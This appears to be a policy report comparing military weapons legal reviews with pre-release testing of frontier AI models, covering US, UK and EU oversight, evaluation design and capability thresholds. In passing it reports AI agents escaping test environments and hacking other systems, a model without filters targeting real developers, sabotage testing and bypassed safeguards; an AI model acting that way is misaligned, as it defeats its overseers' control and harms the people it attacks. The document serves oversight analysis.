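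A buyer could still reasonably have used the tests to choose the better of two bomblets. The M85 failed much less often in Lebanon than the older American bomblets, as the tests would have suggested, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct device. But nobody could safely have used the tests to predict how many duds would be left in a village.

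Governments and commanders relied on the low figures. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines and helped produce the 2007 study, says the makers' results persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy the M85. British commanders in Iraq assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would mean about 760 duds among the 102,802 bomblets they fired. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there recalled finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in total.

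Buyers and commanders relied on the claimed failure rate, but none of this shows that a legal reviewer did. The M85 is therefore good evidence about test data but not an example of a failed review. A reviewer could easily have made the same mistake, because the ICRC tells reviewers to collect failure rates. A reviewer who accepted the 1% figure would have expected 49 dud submunitions from every 100 shells, while the rate in Lebanon implies about 490.

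Governments are still arguing about this. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) accompanied the M85 study when it was republished after Lithuania withdrew from the treaty banning cluster munitions. The notice rejects recent claims that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms have largely solved the problem. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against these weapons, so it is not neutral, but one of the study's three authors was the chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment.

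### When soldiers use a weapon differently

A reviewer assesses a weapon's normal or expected use, but that expectation can be wrong even when nobody intends to break the rules. Reassuring test results, for example, can change how soldiers behave. King and colleagues cite the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using M85 submunitions with less care. The British fired most of them around Basra, and Human Rights Watch later found duds in several parts of the city.

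The best-known dispute about expected use concerns Raufoss 12.7 mm multipurpose ammunition, a Norwegian design for heavy rifles and machine guns. The round contains a small explosive and incendiary charge and is intended for use against equipment, such as light vehicles and aircraft on the ground. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Buchan identifies as the origin of the duty to review weapons, states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Tests that the ICRC commissioned in the late 1990s indicated that the Raufoss round could explode inside a human body. Governments that used the round disputed the test findings and defended it as ammunition for use against equipment.

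Both sides could accept the test results and still disagree about the law, because much depends on which targets a reviewer treats as expected. Firing at a parked aircraft is an expected use. But a machine gunner firing at a vehicle is unlikely to change ammunition when the crew jump out and shoot back. If that happens regularly, a reviewer can hardly dismiss it as misuse and ought to assess it. An instruction to use the round only against equipment would not help unless soldiers could follow it in a fight.

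Reviewers can correct a mistaken expectation only if they learn what happened after the weapon was used. In July 2003 a British member of parliament asked what reviews the Ministry of Defence had made of civilian casualties from unexploded cluster submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. The minister for the armed forces replied that it had made none, according to *Out of Balance* (2005), a study by the British campaign group Landmine Action. Yet *UXO and proportionality assessments* (Moyes, 2007) reports that the ministry considered the risk of unexploded munitions when it judged whether attacks with air-dropped cluster munitions were proportionate. The ministry was therefore estimating a harm without checking its estimates against the casualties.

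Defenders reply that a review made before fielding was never meant to be the only safeguard, since commanders still have to judge each attack and reviewers can reopen a case. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 said there was no evidence that states revisited their reviews when new information emerged from the battlefield. The Netherlands is a partial counterexample. Dutch reviewers re-examined one of their opinions in 2015 and changed it extensively, and they can also require another review after a fixed period. But Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say what prompted the 2015 change, so it may have had nothing to do with experience in the field.

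### Four problems with military AI

Goussac and Liivoja consider legal reviews essential for military AI, partly because it has no international inspection system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. But they identify four features of the technology that make reviews less effective, three of which worsen weaknesses already visible in reviews of ordinary weapons.

AI creates a new problem for weapons reviews because it is a set of techniques that armed forces can use for almost anything, from choosing targets to scheduling repairs. A reviewer of an artillery shell can concentrate on the law of war, but a reviewer of an AI system may also have to consider human rights law if the forces will use it outside armed conflict, or the law on self-defence if it will inform a decision to use force in the first place. The Lieber Institute post adds that some systems don't fit the usual categories.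 For example, an AI-controlled boat that only gathers intelligence isn't obviously a weapon, but it may still raise legal questions.

AI systems also keep changing after delivery, so the armed forces are buying something closer to a service than a product. By contrast, the M85 submunitions that landed in Lebanon in 2006 were made in 1990 and had changed only by ageing. At some point an updated AI system has changed enough to need another review, but states disagree on when.

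Reliability is also harder to judge. Goussac and Liivoja describe AI systems as opaque, because people can't easily inspect their reasoning, and brittle, because they may perform badly in conditions that their training data did not cover. An enemy can also tamper with them, exploiting weaknesses that ordinary tests might never reveal. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus's appearance so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military vehicle.

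When testers cannot see how an AI system reaches its results, its failures are harder to explain and its successes are harder to trust. King and colleagues could pick up a dud M85 and often see what had gone wrong, such as a crushed fuze or a torn ribbon. If an AI system correctly distinguishes soldiers from civilians in every trial, the testers may still not know why. Buchan writes that without an explanation, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement".

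The fourth problem is that companies hold much of the knowledge a reviewer needs. A state remains legally responsible for the review, but trade secrets, liability concerns and security classification can keep it from getting this information. Reviewers may also lack the technical training to understand what they receive. Depending on the manufacturer is a more serious problem for AI than for bomblets. Norway could fire thousands of M85s onto a mountainside and count the explosions, but a ministry without AI specialists would struggle to run an equally informative test of a large neural network.

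Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, the reviewers could limit the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control whenever it is in use. If such limits proved impossible or inadequate, they could find that the forces may not use the system at all. This standard is demanding, and a ministry in a hurry will be tempted to relax it, but it gives reviewers something useful to do when the evidence is poor.

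### Questions a review cannot settle

Goussac and Liivoja think better methods can ease all four problems. The deeper limit, in their view, is that a review applies existing law and cannot create new rules. A reviewer can ask whether a system complies with the law of war. But if the law does not specify how much human control an attack requires, the reviewer has no authority to decide that for everyone, and reviewers in different countries may reach different answers.

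A reviewer could ask what proportion of M85 bomblets failed, and perhaps get a better estimate than 1%. But whether a 1% failure rate was acceptable for a weapon that armies fire by the million was a political question. Even at that rate, the cluster munitions that Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds. States negotiated over that question and agreed on a treaty in 2008.

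Britain was more optimistic about reviews at talks on autonomous weapons in 2015, saying the Article 36 process was developed "exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". The campaign group Article 36 disagreed, arguing that states should first agree on rules for autonomous weapons, because a series of separate national approvals could set precedents that nobody had considered as a whole. The group supports a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control, but its argument doesn't depend on a ban, because any international rule, strict or lenient, would give reviewers in different countries the same standard to apply.

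The disagreement is mostly about whether national reviews or rules agreed between states should come first. Goussac and Liivoja want both. They expect national reviews to put into practice whatever rules states agree on, and to give states the experience they need to write sensible ones.

### General-purpose models in the armed forces

The hardest case for Article 36 may be a general-purpose model that an armed force buys for office work. According to Buchan, an AI system counts as a means of warfare if it helps to identify targets, but not if it only maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate. The classification therefore depends on how the system is used, and an armed force can switch a general-purpose model from one use to another within minutes.

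Suppose a defence ministry buys access to Model A to draft letters and summarise reports. Its lawyers reasonably conclude that the model is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. Some months later, intelligence officers start pasting in surveillance reports and asking which buildings the enemy is probably using. The model is now helping to choose targets. Most review procedures start with a purchase or a development project, and this new use involved neither, so the lawyers may never hear about it.

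One remedy is to review functions instead of products. The Lieber Institute post supports an approach, which it credits to the legal scholar Damian Copeland, in which reviewers work out what a system does and whether international law regulates any of it. For Model A, the ministry would approve summarising ordinary reports and require a separate review before anyone used the model in targeting. This would probably work for uses the ministry can list. Staff would also have to recognise when they had moved from one function to another, which may not be obvious to an officer who began by asking for a summary.

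The workload could also be a problem. Model A's developer makes three major changes in the nine months after release. A body like Sweden's delegation usually does two or three reviews a year, so if each change needed a full review, this one model would take up a whole year's work. The ministry could avoid some of these reviews by keeping a fixed copy of the model on its own computers once the weights are available. Reviewers would then know which version they had approved, though staff could still find new uses for it.

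Outsiders can't readily tell how states are handling such cases, because states don't have to announce that they have reviewed a general-purpose model or that they have decided no review is necessary. The number of published reviews would therefore be a poor guide to how many states have examined these models.

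## Choosing who reviews and what they can see

When a state reviews a weapon, the reviewer works for the buyer. The buyer can refuse to pay, and the ICRC tells it to judge the weapon's legality for itself rather than rely on the seller's opinion. General-purpose models have no such buyer. Millions of people may use one, but hardly any can examine it first, so someone else has to do it for them, such as the developer, an outside assessor, a government institute or a regulator.

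### Four kinds of reviewer

Developers know their models best. They have the weights, the training records, every earlier version and the engineers who can explain them, and they can delay a release for as long as they like. But they also earn money from the release and decide what to measure, as the makers of the M85 bomblet did.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round those safeguards. Anthropic found that every weaker model it tried could produce the same demonstration attack, and concluded that the bypass was minor. That may well be right, but Anthropic was grading a fault in its own product, and it acknowledged that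 the industry had no agreed scale for grading such faults.

An outside assessor has no model to sell, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show it. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days from first access to GPT-6.2 Astra to its final report. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, but SecureBio had no evident power to insist on it. If the developer also pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to please the developer. Dutch weapons reviewers never take a manufacturer's word that a weapon is legal, and they would probably be just as wary of a consultant the manufacturer had hired.

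Government institutes don't need the developer's money, but they usually need its consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover testing before and after release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that developers also agreed to give CAISI versions of their models with few or no guardrails.

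Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has had similar access. It tested pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In July 2026 it also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

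A regulator can act without the developer's consent because the law gives it that power. The European Commission is now the clearest example. The table shows what each reviewer could do in December 2026.

| Reviewer | What it can see | How long it has | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including weights and training records | As long as it chooses | Yes |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the developer agrees to share | By agreement; SecureBio had 18 days | No |
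| US agencies under the June 2026 executive order | Leading hosted models, preferably in near-final form | Up to 30 days | Not under the order, though the government used export controls to take two models offline in June |
| UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release models that developers volunteer, sometimes without filters | By agreement | No |
| European Commission | Models on the EU market, with a legal right to evaluate them | No fixed period before release | It can restrict a model's access to the market |

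### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the American order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires federal agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

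A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than the partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

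This review is narrow, because a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's test. The order provides for access to models but does not mention training records. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face questions about training data and the results of their own attack tests. It also says the review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

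The order left most practical details to a framework that agencies had to write within 60 days. They finished it in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials had shown selected companies the final version at a meeting but hadn't let them scan or photograph it.

Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework mainly from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts which employees can use it and logs their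 access. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which reduces the risk of testing a version that nobody will use.

A month later, companies still didn't know how to start the process or who would review their models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

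The exclusion of open models matters a great deal for Model A. If its cyber abilities were strong enough, the government could ask to examine the hosted version before month 0. Publishing the weights in month 9 would apparently fall outside the framework, even though it is the only step in the plan that the developer can't reverse. Officials can do little about weights that people have already downloaded, but that is not a reason to exclude open models from a review that would take place before publication.

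### The export-control letter

The government does have ways to stop a model, and it used one ten days after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

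The letter's legal basis is shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier advisory opinions, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

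The letter followed a report from another company's researchers, three days after launch. The government then worked with Anthropic on a fix, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extremely strong. If that is right, a test before the letter might have led to a quick repair instead of a shutdown of nearly three weeks. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

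The episode also makes the word "voluntary" harder to trust. Semafor reported that the White House asked OpenAI later in June to limit its next model to government-approved users. A developer that has just seen a competitor's products go offline will probably hesitate to refuse such a request.

### Who gets to test first

The government's informal influence soon affected other reviewers too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so withholding Mythos 5.1 could have been a single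 company's decision.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

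That reason makes some sense. If a new model can find unknown flaws in government networks, the government will want to fix them before more people get the model. But the reason would make more sense if the delay also applied to the public. Once these models went on general sale, British testers could presumably sign up like anyone else. They stood to lose the chance to test before launch, when a developer can still change its plans, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers never see.

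Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called a British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said a tester that relies on voluntary participation "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing.

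On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute still has no right to that access.

Britain doesn't rely on its allies' weapons reviews, so unsurprisingly it wants its own tests of AI models. An American review based on a classified test would be especially hard to rely on without access to the results. If Britain had to wait for American agencies, it would have to either trust them or repeat the work after the model was released.

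### Europe, Illinois and the Anthropic bill

The European Commission has had much stronger formal powers since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

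However, the Act doesn't make a developer wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can order a model withdrawn, but it is unlikely to examine every model before release. For Model A, this would work fairly well until month 9, after which a withdrawal order would not affect downloaded copies.

The powers are also new. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These cases may show how much access the Commission can get in practice.

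American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to publish the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes this approach as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment. Illinois's July 2026 law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

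An annual audit would usually come too late to influence the release of any one model. One tracker put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, according to R&D World (2026). At that pace, a developer would release about seven models between audits. An auditor could still check whether the company followed its own testing rules for all seven.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though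 the company said that wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

If a court's approval were required, a judge would at least ask to see the evidence. In June, every customer lost access to two products because of an official's letter, before anyone had tested the legal theory behind it. But it is hard to show that harm is "imminent" when a model's uses are still unknown. Because Model A's harmful use was unforeseen, no government lawyer could have described it to a judge in advance, let alone shown that the harm was imminent.

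New Zealand's armed forces can't bring a weapon into service until a legal official has reviewed and approved it, so doubt delays the weapon, whereas under the Anthropic bill it would favour release. Requiring such approval for every chatbot update would be absurd, but it looks much more reasonable for a release that can't be undone.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the American order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency has the access to catch a mistake.

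This slightly overstates the director's role. The order assigns the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to build the test together, and the director must consult other officials before making a determination. But the order doesn't let those officials overrule the director, and they all work for the same administration. Weapons reviewers have less freedom because they apply treaties that states wrote. In Britain, a second lawyer also has to sign the advice, which provides a check even though the review is about as secret as the NSA's test.

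A second team of testers can change whether a model is reviewed. Suppose the classified test contains 40 hacking tasks, and a model that solves at least 20 counts as covered. Government testers get Model A to solve 18, so it isn't reviewed. Another team, with better tools and more patience, might get it to solve 24. If only the government team runs the test, nobody will know that the model should have been covered.

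There are strong reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret. If they were public, developers could train on them, even by accident, and a high score would mean less. Tasks built around real, unrepaired flaws would also show criminals where to find those flaws. Neither reason justifies keeping companies from knowing whom to contact to start a review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classified thresholds also give the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

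Secrecy causes other problems too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that keeping it secret favours the big companies that have seen it, since the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, and Senator Budd asked in a letter for publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A Semafor columnist's less sinister explanation is that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide.

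Under Liu's remedy, the tasks would stay secret. Federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as third-party assessors, while government agencies kept the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on the developers. They also have working relationships with the agencies they would be checking, which Liu counts as an advantage. They would probably catch a technical error, but it is less clear that they would stand up to an agency that badly wanted a particular answer.

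Liu admits that another assessor would take time and resources, and developers have reason to worry about the time. If a second team started only after the government's 30 days and needed the 18 days that SecureBio took, the review would last 48 days, almost the whole 49-day gap between one leading lab's releases. But the teams could work at the same time and compare results at the end, which would add a few days at most. The need for speed is therefore a poor argument against a second assessor if the reviews run in parallel. The need for secrecy doesn't rule one out either, provided its staff have clearance.

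### What the reviewer of Model A should ask for

Suppose an outside team agrees to review Model A before month 0. It has no legal powers, so anything it needs has to be in the agreement with the developer. It should ask for at least the following:

- The version that the developer intends to release, with its safeguards on, and every later candidate. Otherwise the report may describe a model that no customer ever uses.
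- The same model with its filters off and as few trained refusals as possible. A refusal can hide an ability, and after month 9 anyone will be able to remove the safeguards. The team should run this version on an isolated network. In the British test of July 2026, Mythos 5 without its filters went after real software developers.
- A way to fine-tune the model and connect it to tools, on the developer's computers if necessary. The developer already plans to offer fine-tuning in month 2 and a browser and email in month 5, so these are expected uses and the reviewer can't dismiss them as misuse.
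- The developer's own test results, with full transcripts and including any tests it abandoned, plus a description of the training data in dangerous subjects. The M85's buyers saw a failure rate without enough of the conditions behind it. A reviewer who sees only Model A's scores could make the same mistake, and would not know whether the model had met the test questions in training.
- Permission to publish a summary that the developer can check for secrets but can't rewrite, and to take an urgent danger to the government.

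The team does not need its own copy of the weights before month 0, as long as it can run and fine-tune the model freely on the developer's machines. Each extra copy increases the risk that the weights will be stolen. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about gathering sensitive model details in federal systems.

The team also needs enough time, because a single test can take up much of a 30-day review. To be 95% confident that the safeguards fail on fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests of a certain kind, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A computer can send those requests in an afternoon, but specialists may have to read the answers to tell harmless replies from usable instructions. Five specialists who each read 40 answers a day would take 15 working days.

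Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so six would remain after the first 15. If the developer then replaced the model with a new version, the specialists could read only 1,200 more answers. Even if they found no failures, they could rule out only a failure rate above about one in 400. The agreement should therefore give the team 30 days with the model and another 15 working days if the developer makes a substantial change to its safeguards.

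## Deciding which uses and capabilities to test

One test of the safeguards could take up most of the outside team's 30 days with Model A. The team has to choose what else to test before anyone knows what people will do with the model. Its tests will be quite different depending on whether it starts from the uses it expects, the misuse it can foresee, the model's separate functions, or the worst harms the model might help someone cause.

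### Expected use

Weapons reviewers start from normal or expected use. Model A's reviewers can do much the same by studying the logs of the developer's previous model. If 2% of the requests in those logs were questions about health, Model A would get about 2 million such questions a day. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, for example by giving a child's dose of medicine that is ten times too high, about 200 people a day would get a dangerous answer through ordinary use.

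Tests based on real requests take little effort, and they reveal the faults most people will meet. But logs of those requests only record what people asked of a weaker model. Few people would have kept pasting old ciphers into a model that couldn't read them, so the logs would have contained little sign of this autumn's code-breaking.

Weapons reviewers can exclude most misuse from their reviews because the state commands the soldiers who use the weapons. If the team reviewing Model A did the same, it would never test for fraud or hacking, even though no one has that kind of authority over the model's users.

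### Foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as expected use. The Act defines this misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Applying this definition requires an intended purpose, which Model A doesn't have.

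For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to deal with "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice* (2025) from the European Commission's AI Office sets out a voluntary procedure for doing this. Developers who follow it identify the systemic risks, write scenarios for each, analyse them and decide which risks are acceptable. They also send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

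Writing scenarios helps because it forces the team to say who would misuse the model and how, but the list soon becomes too long. If the team thinks of 200 kinds of misuse and tries 100 requests for each, its five specialists would need 100 working days to read the answers. The list would also leave out Model A's one-in-a-million harmful use, which nobody thought of before release.

### Functions and the rules that govern them

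The team could also use Damian Copeland's idea of reviewing functions instead of whole products. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland apply it to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step. They advise reviewers to identify each function to which a legal rule applies and test whether the system can perform it lawfully.

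Reviewers of an ordinary machine gun, for example, don't ask whether it will fire on a surrendering soldier, because they assume the gunner will obey the law. But if software decides when to fire, they have to test whether it can recognise a surrender.

Sanders and Copeland suggest recording how well the system complies with each rule in different light, weather and terrain. In their example, a drone can identify a military target to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewers would then recommend restricting that task in poor visibility.

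For Model A, the approach works best when the model takes over a decision from a person. Until Model A gets the email tool in month 5, it can draft an email, but a person decides whether to send it. After that it can send the email itself, so the team should test whether it leaks private information or writes to the wrong people. If a company uses it to sort job applications, discrimination law applies. Hardly any rules apply to proofreading a poem, so the team can safely skip testing that use.

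However, a reviewer who looked only for legal duties would miss some dangerous abilities, such as explaining how viruses spread, which is legal almost everywhere. It is also impossible to list every function of a general-purpose model. Armed forces face a smaller version of this problem when they decide which AI tools need a legal review. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look for guidance in the criteria that lawyers use for cyber weapons.

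### Working back from a severe harm

Leading developers start with a few catastrophic harms and work back to the abilities that could contribute to them. They then set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or must not go ahead.

Suppose Model A's reviewers are assessing the risk that someone with an undergraduate science degree makes a known disease agent and releases it, killing thousands of people. They list the steps this would take and estimate how likely the person is to complete each one. The figures here are invented.

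| Step | Chance with the internet only | Chance with a very helpful model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 50% | 90% | 1.8 times |
| Obtain the materials | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times |
| Produce the agent in a laboratory | 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Prepare and release it | 30% | 36% | 1.2 times |
| All four steps | 0.15% | About 1.5% | About 10 times |

The team should concentrate on laboratory work, where a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of success triples the overall chance. The chance of success in planning rises by 40 points, but that multiplies the overall chance by only 1.8. This calculation is crude because it assumes one attempt at each step, and a patient attacker could try again, but it is good enough for choosing a test.

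In the most direct test, novices would do a harmless version of the laboratory work, some with the model and some with only the internet. The team would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. It can't recruit, train and supervise 280 people in 30 days, so it uses a written test of 100 laboratory problems instead. Suppose novices with only the internet solve 20 of these problems and experienced specialists solve 45.

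The team must fix the threshold before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to set it just above whatever Model A scores. The team could decide that Model A crosses the threshold if novices using it solve 45 problems, as many as the specialists. It should also set a warning line, perhaps at 35, because later fine-tuning and tools may raise the score. If novices with Model A solved 38, the team would report that the model was below the threshold but close enough that it should be reviewed again before each planned change.

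### Three companies' thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds.

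OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* work similarly. The table compares their first biology thresholds and the other areas the frameworks cover.

| Framework | First biology and chemistry threshold | Other areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophe | Sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
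| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Cybersecurity; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned AI |

Thresholds are useful for rare and terrible uses. A sample of ordinary traffic might include no requests for help with a biological weapon, but the team can still measure whether Model A could help, without guessing who will ask.

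Thresholds for review should be based on a model's abilities rather than the computing power used to train it, although computing power is easier to measure. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's armed forces use models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models. A reviewer who examined only the largest models would miss such systems.

The thresholds are still vaguely defined. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. It recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unconditionally or on its own, but it commits to keeping certain protections in place once its models reach the chemical and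 biological thresholds.

### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

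Anthropic had been less confident in this judgment since the summer. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It had revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it launched Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change to track the threat better. That may be true, but a threshold is a less convincing commitment if the company rewrites it shortly before a close decision.

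The evidence on Mythos 5.1, released in September, shows how Anthropic makes these decisions. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.58 on an automated test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. On another automated test, predicting how RNA sequences would behave, it beat the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants.

The model did less well in the exercises with people. Biology experts who worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 without trained refusals rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The model made overoptimistic plans, rarely produced new ideas, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Anthropic decided that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2.

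The decision therefore rested heavily on the opinions of a small number of people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises this dependence on human evaluations as a concern. It also reports that, as far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May. Relying on people makes sense because no automated test can easily measure strategic judgment. But a few experts can disagree a lot. Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

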